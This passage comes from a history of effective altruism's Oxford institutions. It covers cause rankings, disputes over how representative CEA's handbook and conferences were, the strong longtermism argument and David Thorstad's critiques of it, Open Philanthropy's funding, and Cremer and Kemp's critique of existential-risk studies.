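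80,000 Hours had moved earlier. Todd credits FHI's researchers with first showing its staff what follows for choosing a problem if future generations matter. In January 2014, months before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, 80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?* (2014) scored eleven causes out of five. Global catastrophic risks came third and global health sixth:

| Cause | Importance | Tractability | Uncrowdedness |
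|---|---|---|---|
| Research on priorities | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Promoting effective altruism | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Global catastrophic risks | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Global health | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Global health scored far higher on tractability, because trials had already shown that cheap measures such as bed nets work. It scored lower on importance, which was judged by effects on the long-run future. Someone who gave less weight to distant generations could easily have reversed the order, and 80,000 Hours called the scores informed guesses. It also admitted that it might be biased about the two top-ranked causes, since its parent charity supported one and it worked on the other.

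*The four big challenges*, an 80,000 Hours page from about 2015, puts extreme poverty first and catastrophic risks third. It lists the causes with the most support among readers, rather than those the staff thought best, so the order doesn't necessarily mark a step back.

In 2016, 80,000 Hours rated risks from AI highest of ten problems and health in poor countries lowest, and judged AI over a thousand times more promising. Todd says that the staff had followed the subject for years, but that in 2016 a neural network mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected. AI has topped the list ever since, according to 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025). The organisation still considers even the problems near the bottom of its list, including global health, far more pressing than what most people work on.

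FHI supplied the argument about future generations, and 80,000 Hours came to think, because of progress in AI, that this one risk deserved most of the attention. Later developments in AI make that conclusion look right. Many of the movement's members disagreed about how much future people should count, and those developments don't settle that question.

### Complaints about who was speaking for the movement

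80,000 Hours published its ranking as its own opinion. This was harder for CEA, which ran projects with "effective altruism" in their names. The introduction to the first *EA Handbook*, published in 2015, referred readers to organisations including GiveWell, Animal Charity Evaluators and research centres that test anti-poverty programmes. In 2018 CEA released a second edition, edited by Max Dalton, who later ran CEA.

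In the comments on *Announcing the Effective Altruism Handbook* (2018), one reader calculated that AI took up 45.7% of the handbook's pages about causes. More than half of the articles on animals and on poverty dealt with reasons for choosing another cause. The reader also pointed out that only 16% of respondents to the movement's survey had put AI first. Among respondents who worked full-time for nonprofits, 11% chose AI and 44% chose poverty. The reader complained that CEA was using its position to "dominate the conversation" and presenting the result as a consensus.

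Another commenter replied with a headcount of staff at effective altruist organisations. About two-thirds worked for groups focused on the far future, 22% on poverty and 12% on animals, so a handbook with a lot of AI in it seemed roughly representative. Both counts may be accurate, since the survey covered people who identified with the movement and the headcount covered people with jobs in it. But the number of jobs depends on what donors will pay for, so a handbook based on the headcount will also tend to reflect donors' priorities.

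Dalton answered that AI risk needed more background because it was unusual and easily misunderstood. He apologised for using only articles and talks that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had produced or hosted, and promised to add others, though these apparently never appeared. CEA later wrote in *Mistakes we've made* that the book had really represented the views of some of its staff.

The conferences caused a similar argument. *Problems with EA representativeness and how to solve it*, a 2018 forum post, counted 11.5 hours of talks that year on existential risk, 4.5 on animals and 3 on global poverty. CEA's curator for the event replied with a different breakdown, in which 25% of talks were about AI and other catastrophic risks, 21% about animals and 14% about global health. The rest covered government policy, the movement itself and other topics. Without those, which the post mostly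 left out, catastrophic risks made up 42% of talks in the curator's count, compared with 61% of hours in the post's. They were still the largest group, but by a much smaller margin. The curator had also begun consulting about 25 people outside CEA, but did not name them.

The critic was more worried about the effect over time. If a conference offered little to people who work on poverty, they would stop coming, and a survey of the remaining audience would then seem to show that everyone preferred existential risk. The critic gave no attendance numbers to prove that this had happened, but said that many leading figures in poverty work did not go.

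CEA has since conceded much of the general charge. From late 2017 until early 2021, the reading list on the homepage of effectivealtruism.org, which CEA ran, had nothing on global poverty, then the most popular cause in the survey. CEA kept the name Leaders Forum even as a growing share of its guests came from organisations working on catastrophic risks. An advanced course gave little attention to poverty or animals until 2022. These admissions are easy to believe because they are against CEA's interest. Dalton went further in a 2019 forum comment, writing that CEA had a history of pushing longtermism in somewhat underhand ways.

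Dalton wanted CEA's content to reflect the range of expert opinion rather than simply copy the survey. He at one point guessed that 70–80% of it should be about existential risk or have longtermist motives, and later lowered this to about 60%. This approach has some merit, since people who have studied a question for years may know more about it than newcomers. But there were few experts on which cause matters most, and many of them worked in or near organisations that had already decided the question.

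### What Oxford did not control

Oxford gave the movement its name and many of its shared services, but other people started parts of it elsewhere. Several communities began to converge in the late 2000s, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Effective altruism*. One formed around GiveWell, an American charity evaluator. Another included FHI, the online forum LessWrong, and the Singularity Institute in California, which studied AI safety.

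GiveWell did not depend on CEA for research or donors, and Ord relied partly on GiveWell's findings when recommending charities. Its GiveWell Labs project became Open Philanthropy, which began in America and later funded much of the work in Oxford. Peter Singer, who taught at Princeton, probably did as much as anyone to spread the term "effective altruism", through a TED talk in 2013.

CEA sometimes had little control even over projects that carried its name. In 2016 two of its American staff ran the Pareto Fellowship, a summer programme near San Francisco for students and people early in their careers. Leverage Research and a sister organisation provided the building and much of the teaching, which some fellows had not expected. Applicants described the interviews as unprofessional and deeply uncomfortable. CEA says its leadership was not following most of the American team's work at the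 time. It ended the fellowship after one summer and has not worked with Leverage since 2018.

In early 2022 CEA also gave up part of its work with students, passing its support for groups at top universities to Open Philanthropy. That work had not gone as CEA hoped. Open Philanthropy gave the groups money but no training or advice, and by the end of the year CEA was considering whether to offer those again.

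## 2018–2024: The Global Priorities Institute and academic longtermism

CEA and 80,000 Hours gave advice that depended on unsettled questions in philosophy and economics, such as how much future people count and whether a donor should prefer a certain benefit to a tiny chance of an enormous one. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) tried to make these questions an ordinary academic subject. On its homepage, GPI wrote that it favoured projects that "the normal run of academic research" was unlikely to produce.

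Hilary Greaves, a philosopher who has written on population ethics, discounting and uncertainty, was GPI's founding director from 2017, the year before it opened, until 2022, according to a biography from The Portobello Bookshop. Eva Vivalt, an economist, later took leave from the University of Toronto to run the institute. Vivalt had combined the results of many studies to find the best anti-poverty programmes, but learned that the results varied too much to identify them. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt wrote that GPI's economics had been mostly theoretical and that it needed more empirical research. Vivalt also wanted to expand into psychology and to see whether GPI had anything useful to add on AI.

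### Writing for the journals

FHI issued some of its less conventional work as technical reports and may have left more of it in private documents. GPI released its drafts in a numbered working paper series, which also included papers by outsiders. Many of the working papers later appeared in journals. GPI's philosophers published in *Ethics*, *Noûs*, *The Journal of Philosophy* and *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, which are among the most selective journals in the field.

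The Global Priorities Institute's own economists had less success of this kind. Its publication list marks staff and affiliates separately, and every paper there from the *American Economic Review* or *Econometrica* is by an affiliate. Vivalt planned to build up this network of outside affiliates.

Greaves and Will MacAskill had circulated a version of their main paper on longtermism by 2019, but it did not come out in a book until 2025, in a volume Greaves co-edited. In the meantime, people debated the working paper. GPI also published short summaries for readers who were unlikely to read the full papers, such as Thornley's *Summary* of that paper and Harris's *Summary* of a reply to it.

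Bostrom kept ordinary academic duties away from FHI's researchers, whereas GPI's fellowships, student workshops and predoctoral posts were for people who hoped for ordinary academic careers. Vivalt noted how competitive those careers are and wanted to find outside mentors for some of the junior researchers. GPI named its two lecture series after scholars familiar even to academics who had never heard of effective altruism: Derek Parfit, a philosopher known for his work on future generations, and Tony Atkinson, an economist who studied inequality.

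### What a research agenda does

GPI published research agendas for philosophy, economics and psychology. These told other academics which questions GPI considered important and still open.

A doctoral student needs a question that is unanswered, that a supervisor will accept, and that other people will want to read about. A research agenda helps the student find unanswered questions. GPI's workshops and working papers helped with the other two requirements by giving the student an audience. The student did not have to agree with GPI, but someone who spends four years on whether to discount the welfare of future people will probably go on to teach the subject and review other people's papers on it.

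Six titles on GPI's publication list, for example, are about "fanaticism" or tiny probabilities. They address whether a minute chance of a vast benefit can outweigh a smaller but certain one. This had been a fairly obscure problem in decision theory, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to fund work on extinction. The six include Wilkinson's "In Defence of Fanaticism" and Tarsney's "Against Anti-Fanaticism", and two of them have no author from GPI's staff.

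Others also influenced GPI's agenda. Vivalt planned to revise it and invited suggestions. By the time GPI closed in 2025, the agenda had sections on risks from AI and on digital minds, meaning computer systems that might be conscious. GPI left its agendas online for others to use.

### The case for strong longtermism

GPI's best-known paper, *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), builds on Bostrom's astronomical-waste argument but relies on fewer of his assumptions. Greaves and MacAskill argue that strong longtermism holds even if the far future begins only a century from now.

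The 2019 version of Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's "The Case for Strong Longtermism" covered decisions in general, but the 2021 version covers only the most important ones, which they take to be how a society or a donor spends money that could go to any cause, and how a person chooses a career. They argue that in these decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the next hundred years. They judge options by the good we can expect from them given what we know now.

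Greaves and MacAskill begin with insecticide-treated bed nets as a benchmark for doing good in the near future, since these save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They concede that something more speculative might do better, but say that even a much higher figure would leave the argument largely intact.

Greaves and MacAskill's next premise is that the expected number of future lives is vast. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years with ten billion people in each century, there will be 10^14 more lives. If it fills the solar system, there could be 10^27, and if it settles the Milky Way, 10^36. An expected number is an average weighted by probability, so the largest scenarios dominate it. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of filling the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives to the expected number. They use 10^24 as their main estimate. Because some readers will distrust a figure that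 comes from science-fiction scenarios, they also use a low estimate of 10^18 and a "restricted" one of 10^14, which leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

Greaves and MacAskill also need to show that we can affect the far future on purpose. The effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict, so they look for exceptions in what they call persistent states, which last for an extremely long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity will not evolve a second time. Another is a world controlled by a superintelligent AI, which could copy itself indefinitely and keep the same goals. If we can change the odds of entering a good persistent state rather than a bad one, the effect does not fade.

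The last premises are moral. For simplicity, Greaves and MacAskill assume that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare, then relax this assumption in several ways. Someone who thinks it is no loss if happy people never exist will mind extinction less, but will still care whether the billions who do exist live under a tyrannical AI. But the argument needs future welfare to count about as much as present welfare, and they accept that even a modest discount would defeat it.

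The argument so far concerns which options are better. To show what we ought to do, they add that when the stakes are very high, the personal cost is fairly small and no serious moral rule forbids it, we ought to choose an option close to the best. They deny that this could justify atrocities, because the rules against those are close to absolute and there is nearly always a less brutal way to do as much good.

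### The calculation for pandemics and AI

Greaves and MacAskill take their pandemic figures from a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They average two of its estimates to get a risk of about 1 in 22,000 that a pandemic will wipe out humanity in the next hundred years. They assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce this risk by 1%, or about 1 in 2.2 million. Each $100 would therefore lower the chance of extinction by about 1.8 × 10^-16.

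If 10^24 future lives are at stake, $100 saves about 180 million of them. With 10^18 at stake it saves 180, and with 10^14 it saves 0.018, slightly fewer than the same $100 would save if spent on bed nets.

The AI example does better. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at no less than 0.1% this century, and think $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. On these figures, each $100 lowers the risk by 10^-12 and saves 100 lives even on the restricted estimate. If we leave out space and digital minds, AI is the only one of their options for new spending that beats bed nets, but it also has the least evidence behind it. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on what AI safety spending achieves.

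Greaves and MacAskill list the cost-effectiveness figures among the weakest points of their case, along with "cluelessness", the worry that we cannot tell what will matter in the long run. They imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity by force because speeding up the scientific revolution would not have occurred to them. They reply that we can only act on the considerations we know about, and that their figures already allow for our ignorance. Their reply shows that acting on such figures can be rational, but it gives little reason to think the figures are right.

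### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, then a philosopher at GPI, wrote the most sustained criticism. GPI published his first reply, *The scope of longtermism* (Thorstad, 2021), in June 2021, the same month as Greaves and MacAskill's paper. Thorstad argues that far-future benefits outweigh everything else in fewer decisions than longtermists suppose.

He allows that they may have done so in at least one case. From the 1990s, the United States spent about $70 million to find large asteroids near Earth. Thorstad puts the cost at about $7 for each expected life saved, even if the future holds only 10^13 lives. That figure looks too low, because it seems to leave out the odds of an impact. On his assumptions, a large asteroid strikes once in 6,000 centuries, and an undetected one has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. The survey could then save at most about 1,700 expected lives,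 at roughly $42,000 each. With 10^18 future lives, the cost per life drops below a dollar, so his concession holds for anyone who expects a large enough future.

Thorstad argues that most decisions are less favourable. Very large long-term effects may be so improbable that they add almost nothing to the expected value. Suppose the possible effects of an action follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten lives. The chance of saving more than fifty is then under one in a million, and the chance of saving a trillion is too small to matter. We may also have too little evidence to predict whether the lasting effects will be good or bad, and we may not have thought of the action that would be best for the far future.

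Greaves and MacAskill had already given a partial answer in their paper, which is that private donors can also pay for asteroid detection through groups such as the Planetary Society. Anyone with money to give therefore has at least one option of the kind that Thorstad accepts. On their low estimate, a further $100 of detection work saves 0.3 lives, twelve times as many as $100 of bed nets, but on their restricted estimate it saves 0.00003, far fewer than bed nets.

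Thorstad's later papers question how large the future is likely to be. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he points out that many people who want to prevent extinction also think it is quite likely. Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad shows that a higher risk can make prevention less urgent, although the opposite seems natural.

Suppose that every century carries the same risk of extinction and has the same value. If the risk is 20%, getting through this century gains us, on average, this one and four more. If the risk is 1%, it gains us a hundred centuries. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth the same in both cases. At 20%, it removes two percentage points of risk to a future of five centuries, and at 1%, it removes a tenth of a point of risk to a future of a hundred, so both reductions are worth a tenth of a century.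 In general, reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *f* centuries, whatever the risk was. Eliminating it completely would be worth one century, which is a great deal but not an astronomical amount.

The result changes if later centuries are much more valuable than this one, or if the danger is temporary. Thorstad calls the second possibility the "time of perils", a period of high risk that ends once humanity learns to control its technology. If the risk is 20% for two centuries and 0.01% per century after that, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. The same reduction is worth three centuries if the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, and a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend with someone who has the same chance every day this year. The first should do everything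 possible to survive, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

He then considers three reasons to expect a short period of danger, and finds each of them weak:

- Humanity may become wiser. But even if all countries united, Thorstad reckons, they would have at most about twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as a single large country has now, and the argument needs a far bigger change.
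- Richer societies may spend more on safety. An economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts this, but it treats consumption as the source of the danger, when most of the people who worry about extinction blame new technology.
- Humanity may settle other planets. This would help against asteroids, but probably not against a hostile AI or an engineered virus that could travel to Mars.

Thorstad leaves out a fourth reason the period of danger might end, which is that advanced AI might manage the other risks. He thinks this possibility needs more space than a paper allows. The gap is large because many longtermists expect AI to determine whether the danger ends, and an argument that sets AI aside will not persuade them.

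### How the answer changes

Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) applies this reasoning to published estimates, including Greaves and MacAskill's. *Ethics* published a version in 2024.

One of the mistakes is to treat a small reduction in the total risk over all future time as a small achievement. Bostrom had argued that, with 10^16 lives to come, reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. But for humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century has to stay below about two in a million. Many longtermists think this century's risk is around 15 or 20%. No single generation can keep the risk so low for ten million centuries, because it would have to persuade every later generation to do the same.

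Another mistake is to ignore background risk, the chance that something else kills us after we have dealt with one threat. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate is that 10^14 people will live on Earth in the future. Thorstad recalculates this as 10^12 with a constant risk of 1% per century, and 4 × 10^10 with a risk of 20%. The lower half of this table shows the results of using his figures in their two calculations. For comparison, $100 spent on bed nets saves 0.025 lives.

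| Assumption about the future | Expected future lives | Lives saved per $100, pandemics | Lives saved per $100, AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 10^24 | 180 million | 1 trillion |
| Low estimate | 10^18 | 180 | 1 million |
| Restricted estimate | 10^14 | 0.018 | 100 |
| Earth only, 0.1% risk per century | 10^13 | 0.0018 | 10 |
| Earth only, 1% risk per century | 10^12 | 0.00018 | 1 |
| Earth only, 20% risk per century | 4 × 10^10 | 0.000007 | 0.04 |

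At a 20% risk, preventing pandemics costs about $14 million for each future life. Bed nets are clearly better, unless the pandemic spending also saves enough people who are alive now. AI safety is still slightly better than bed nets, even though the expected future is twenty-five trillion times smaller than in the main estimate. Someone who believes in a 20% risk would probably also attribute much more than 0.1% of it to AI, which would strengthen the case for AI safety. But if $1 billion prevents only 0.1% of AI catastrophes instead of 1%, bed nets are about six times better. So the dispute over AI spending is more about what the money achieves than about the size of the future.

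The third mistake Thorstad identifies is assuming that humanity will fill whatever space it has. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries and are falling elsewhere. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born, even if no catastrophe wipes out humanity. Some groups might keep having large families, but Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that children often don't copy their parents. He leaves digital minds out of this part of the argument, though he agrees that they could multiply much faster than people. Anyone who thinks conscious software is likely therefore has good reason to expect a larger future population than demographers do.

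### The defenders' answer

Thorstad gets his smallest numbers by assuming that the risk stays the same for ever. The usual reply is that nobody can be sure of this. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a forum post, argues that his conclusion requires near-certainty that humanity will never reduce the risk almost to zero. It adds that prevention still easily beats the alternatives even if his corrections make it a hundred times less valuable. Another reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years.

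To see the effect of uncertainty, suppose we think the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1% per century. The expected number of lives on Earth is then half of 4 × 10^10 plus half of 10^13, or about five trillion. Almost all of these lives come from the optimistic case, even though the average risk of about 10% suggests a short future.

Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate of 10^18 expected future lives requires only a one-in-a-billion chance that people will fill the solar system. Someone certain of a constant 20% risk per century would have to reject the estimate, because they would give humanity the same one-in-a-billion chance of lasting even 9,300 more years. But it is hard to see how anyone could be that certain about the policies of people who will live thousands of years from now, so the defenders have the better argument if we are simply adding up expected lives.

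The defenders' case survives the hundredfold reduction only if the estimate of future lives is large to begin with. The reduction cuts the restricted estimate to 10^12 lives, and with that many, pandemic spending is already far less cost-effective than bed nets. The defenders therefore have to rely on space settlement, digital minds or Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI.

Greaves and MacAskill also need to defend multiplying huge numbers by tiny probabilities. They describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, but almost everyone who takes it will save no one and let a thousand people die. They regard this reliance on tiny probabilities as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

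Greaves and MacAskill answer that every known way of avoiding gambles on tiny chances of enormous payoffs has strange results of its own. Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a long series of bets, each slightly less likely to pay off than the one before but with a far larger prize. Anyone who would accept the first bet but refuse the last must at some point turn down an arbitrarily large improvement because of a minute drop in the odds. Greaves and MacAskill also say that a whole society does not face such extreme odds. In their example, spending $1 billion on AI safety has a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and people wear cycle helmets to avoid smaller risks. They admit that for a single donor who gives $10,000, the chance could be more like one in ten billion.

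### *Essays on Longtermism*

In 2025 Oxford University Press published *Essays on Longtermism*, a 608-page collection edited by Greaves, Jacob Barrett and Thorstad. The University of Oxford paid to make it free online. All three editors had worked at GPI, though Barrett and Thorstad had since moved to Vanderbilt University in Tennessee. One chapter is the strong longtermism paper, which Greaves co-wrote and Thorstad has criticised more persistently than anyone else.

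The book includes serious criticism. According to *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, a summary of their chapter, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden accept that we should add up everyone's welfare and treat all times equally, but reject the assumption that the population always recovers from a catastrophe that some people survive. If it doesn't, a war or famine that leaves survivors could also prevent a large share of all future lives, which makes extinction less of a special case. Charlotte Unruh argues against any moral duty to make the future go as well as possible. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves, the institute's founding director, and Tarsney say that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and they reach no firm conclusion about a more ambitious form. This moves some way towards what Thorstad had argued in 2021.

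Researchers from GPI wrote four of the five key objections to longtermism listed on PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. An institute that only wanted to promote longtermism is unlikely to have funded so much criticism of it.

Thorstad deliberately accepted most of his opponents' assumptions so that his arguments might persuade them. He added up total welfare, used expected values and compared the results with the price of a bed net. Both sides judged longtermism by estimating how many lives a sum of money would save. Other contributors to the book rejected parts of this method, but they too were writing about longtermism, a word hardly any philosopher used before 2018. GPI was much more successful at getting academics to study its questions than at getting them to agree on the answers.

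In September 2025, a few weeks after GPI closed, the EA Forum was running an essay competition based on the book. Entrants could take any position but had to respond to one of the book's chapters or themes (Tremlett 2025, *Summary thread*).

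## 2017–2022: Shared funding, staff and offices, and the charge of orthodoxy

GPI's philosophers criticised one another in print, but from 2021 they worked in the same building as FHI and CEA, and all three organisations took money from the same large donor. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge argued that their own field, the study of existential risk, had come to rely on one narrow view of the future and on a few rich people who found that view attractive.

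Grant records and leases can show how concentrated the money, people and offices were, but showing that anyone changed a conclusion to please a donor or a colleague would require other evidence.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy made its first direct grant to FHI in 2016, and began funding CEA in 2017 and GPI in 2018. It lists eight grants to FHI, totaling $20.4 million, and six to GPI, totaling $17.6 million. The table shows these grants by year, in millions of dollars, next to general support for CEA, some of which was for local groups. It leaves out two undated grants to FHI that total $430,000.

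| Year | FHI | GPI | CEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.1 | – | – |
| 2017 | 2.0 | – | 2.5 |
| 2018 | 12.3 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 2019 | – | – | 4.5 |
| 2020 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| 2021 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| 2022 | – | 2.3 | 26.0 |
| 2023 | – | 5.6 | 15.7 |

CEA received more general support in 2022 than in the previous five years combined. By 2024, Open Philanthropy had also given it about $22 million for specific purposes. Some of this was for work far from Oxford, including $8.9 million for a shared office in Harvard Square.

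FHI's large 2018 grant was probably smaller than Sandberg's figure of £13.3 million suggests. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*, the award was for up to £13.4 million over three years. Open Philanthropy had committed only $12.3 million of this, roughly £9–10 million, when it last updated the figure in January 2021. The rest depended on FHI hiring, and the philosophy faculty had frozen hiring in 2020.

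GPI's first grant, £2.4 million over five years, was to pay for three research fellows, two operations staff, visiting researchers and a larger office, according to Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute*. A grant in April 2020 paid for more fellows. Open Philanthropy added £2,391,333 over four years in June 2021 and £2,005,206 over two years in August 2022. In 2023 it recommended two awards for running costs, £2,065,000 in February and £2,395,000 in October.

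Eva Vivalt, GPI's director, objected to this kind of tally in a forum discussion shortly before leaving the institute. Vivalt wrote that GPI's funding had never been as concentrated as Open Philanthropy's website suggested, because GPI had other funders, a grant could pay for work many years later, and the dates on the website did not match when GPI applied for or received the money. The length of the grants supports Vivalt's point about timing, so the table does not show GPI's yearly income. But Vivalt did not name the other funders or say how much they gave, so Open Philanthropy's share of GPI's budget is unclear.

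FHI's other funders are better known, but the roughly £4 million that the Oxford Martin School, Amlin and private donors gave in its first decade was small by comparison.

Cremer and Kemp counted $332 million that Open Philanthropy had given by December 2021 for work on global catastrophic risks, pandemics and AI. FHI and GPI had received about $30 million by then, equal to 9% of that sum. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a new think tank in Washington, received $55 million. Open Philanthropy therefore mattered far more to the Oxford institutes than they did to its budget. Cremer and Kemp understated FHI's dependence, because their figure of "over $14 million" matches the grants up to 2018 and leaves out another $5.6 million from 2020 and 2021.

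Open Philanthropy's headings for its grants give some idea of its aims. It described the first GPI grant as support for effective altruism, and the 2021 grant as a way to get more people researching humanity's long-run future. It lists most of its grants to CEA under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", although CEA also served people working on poverty and animals. It may have relabelled some of the older grants. Still, a charity whose main donor pays from a budget for catastrophic risks has a reason to favour that part of its movement, whatever its staff believe.

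### Overlapping roles

The same few people assessed many of these grants. Nick Beckstead investigated the 2017 grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism* (2017) and the 2018 grants to FHI and GPI. He had written a doctoral thesis on the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future, and for a time he also ran two of CEA's grant funds. A Committee for Effective Altruism Support later took over much of the work. It reviewed a grant to CEA in September 2019, according to Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism*, and in 2020 it reviewed grants to FHI and GPI and for their shared office. If its members had lost confidence in the Oxford circle, all three organisations could have lost funding at once.

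Some researchers also had ties to more than one of the three. Toby Ord was at FHI, but Open Philanthropy listed CEA as the recipient of its $38,350 grant to support *The Precipice*. Will MacAskill, who had helped to start CEA, co-wrote GPI's best-known paper.

Effective Ventures, whose trustees were responsible for both CEA and 80,000 Hours, also handled money for the university institutes. Open Philanthropy sent $400,000 for FHI's administration through Effective Ventures, along with all of GPI's February 2023 grant and part of the next one. Open Philanthropy did not explain why, but one attraction may have been that Effective Ventures could hire staff and sign contracts without the faculty's consent. The arrangement is stronger evidence of a shared organisation than friendships or joint papers, because a charity outside the university held money for running two university institutes.

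Many of these people also came from the same earlier movements. Sandberg has written that the transhumanism of the 1990s led to rationalism, an online movement about thinking more clearly, which led to effective altruism. Each new movement attracted many people who would once have joined the previous one. Sandberg and Bostrom also lodged together in the house of the philosopher Derek Parfit, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025).

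### Ways into the field

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt led FHI's Research Scholars Programme and was known for spotting talented people early. Open Philanthropy paid for much of the programme, which was among the largest parts of the 2018 award. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* also records a February 2020 grant of $939,263 for doctoral positions and another £1.3 million that May to hire more scholars. In 2021 Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, listed a further $3.1 million over two years for FHI's early-career programmes. Undergraduates could also spend a summer at FHI.

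Two of the programme's scholars worked with Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, on a test of whether language models give truthful answers. Ough says major developers still use the test.

FHI's pay and conditions probably affected who worked there. Bostrom told Ough about a Yale law graduate who began as an unpaid intern, doing jobs such as changing the paper in the coffee machine, and then became a junior administrator on a low university salary. He could have gone to a leading Manhattan law firm. People who give up that much usually believe in the work already, so an institute that depends on them can end up with staff who largely agree, even if nobody tests applicants' opinions.

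A student could join one of CEA's local groups, win a place on FHI's scholars programme and then find a job with an allied organisation, and Open Philanthropy might have helped to pay for every step. People who shared Open Philanthropy's priorities were more likely to apply at each step. Academics in most fields also train and select their successors, but those fields usually have more than one large funder. The programme did accept at least one scholar who disagreed, Cremer.

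### Trajan House

Before they moved in with CEA, FHI and GPI both had rooms in Littlegate House, an office building in central Oxford with very few windows. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an occasional visitor, is said to have joked that the lack of windows would make FHI easier for our descendants to simulate on their computers. As the institute grew, its staff squeezed desks into every possible space.

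The university leased about half of Trajan House and CEA leased the rest, according to the University of Oxford's *Trajan House*. The university wanted FHI and GPI to have more room to expand and to "collaborate more closely". Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, dates Open Philanthropy's $776,271 in funding for the shared office to February 2020.

The new building was on the edge of the city and overlooked a graveyard, so Bostrom called it "Corpsewatch Manor". FHI's rooms were not much bigger than the old ones, and boxes sat unopened in them for months. Its senior staff came in less often. The building probably mattered more for the contacts it offered. Ough writes that in the summer of 2022 every other person there seemed to be travelling to and from the Bahamas, where the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was planning large gifts to longtermist causes.

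The university supported the institutes' move into offices shared with CEA. It signed half the lease and hoped for closer collaboration, at least between its own two institutes. A shared kitchen would have made it easier to exchange ideas and hear about jobs, and perhaps more awkward to publish an attack on people who worked in the same offices.

### The argument of *Democratising Risk*

Cremer and Kemp posted their paper online on 28 December 2021. They call the field's dominant view the "techno-utopian approach" and describe it as a combination of transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, which holds that we should create as much wellbeing as possible, including by bringing more happy people into existence. They treat the approach as an ideal type, so a writer can belong to it without accepting every part.

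Cremer and Kemp first object to the definition of existential risk. In Bostrom's version, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. If people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years but made no major technical progress, that would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put the two in the same category.

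Ord avoids this by speaking of humanity's "potential" without saying what it is. He suggests that we should first make ourselves safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with the future. Cremer and Kemp reply that we cannot tell whether our potential is safe until we have some idea of what it is. They accept that nearly everyone would want to avoid certain outcomes, such as a nuclear winter. But people disagree about which other futures would be bad, and a neutral word such as "potential" can hide that. They would therefore study extinction and global catastrophes separately from the ethics of the long-run future.

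This is probably the strongest part of the paper, because it identifies a real gap in Ord's proposal without requiring anyone to reject longtermism. The gap may be small in practice, since many of the dangers that worry Ord would be disasters on almost any view.

They also object to studying hazards one at a time, an objection Cremer repeated to Ough. They think asking whether each hazard could kill everyone is too crude. The UN's climate panel also considers who is exposed to a hazard, how vulnerable they are, and whether the response could make things worse. A medium-sized volcanic eruption would not appear on most lists of existential risks, but it could cause a global disaster if it damaged infrastructure that many countries depend on. A scheme to cool the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere may look fairly safe by itself, but if a war ended it, decades of suppressed warming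 could return very quickly.

Cremer and Kemp complain that the field puts speculative dangers, above all AI, ahead of well-documented ones such as climate change. AI is now a poor example of a speculative danger, because it has advanced so much since 2021. They also thought it inconsistent that researchers who would ban dangerous experiments on viruses seldom proposed stopping or delaying advanced AI, though many of them thought AI was the greater threat. Cremer and Kemp suspected that this was because AI, unlike virus experiments, is central to the techno-utopian future. A simpler explanation is that people thought AI would be much harder to stop, but Cremer and Kemp say they had seen no convincing argument for that.

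Their last main worry is that governments could misuse the idea of existential risk. Governments have often kept emergency powers after the emergency ended, and no emergency sounds worse than extinction. Their chief example is Bostrom's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which considers what we should do if a future invention let almost anyone destroy civilisation. Bostrom describes a system where everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officers can send police or drones to stop a suspect.

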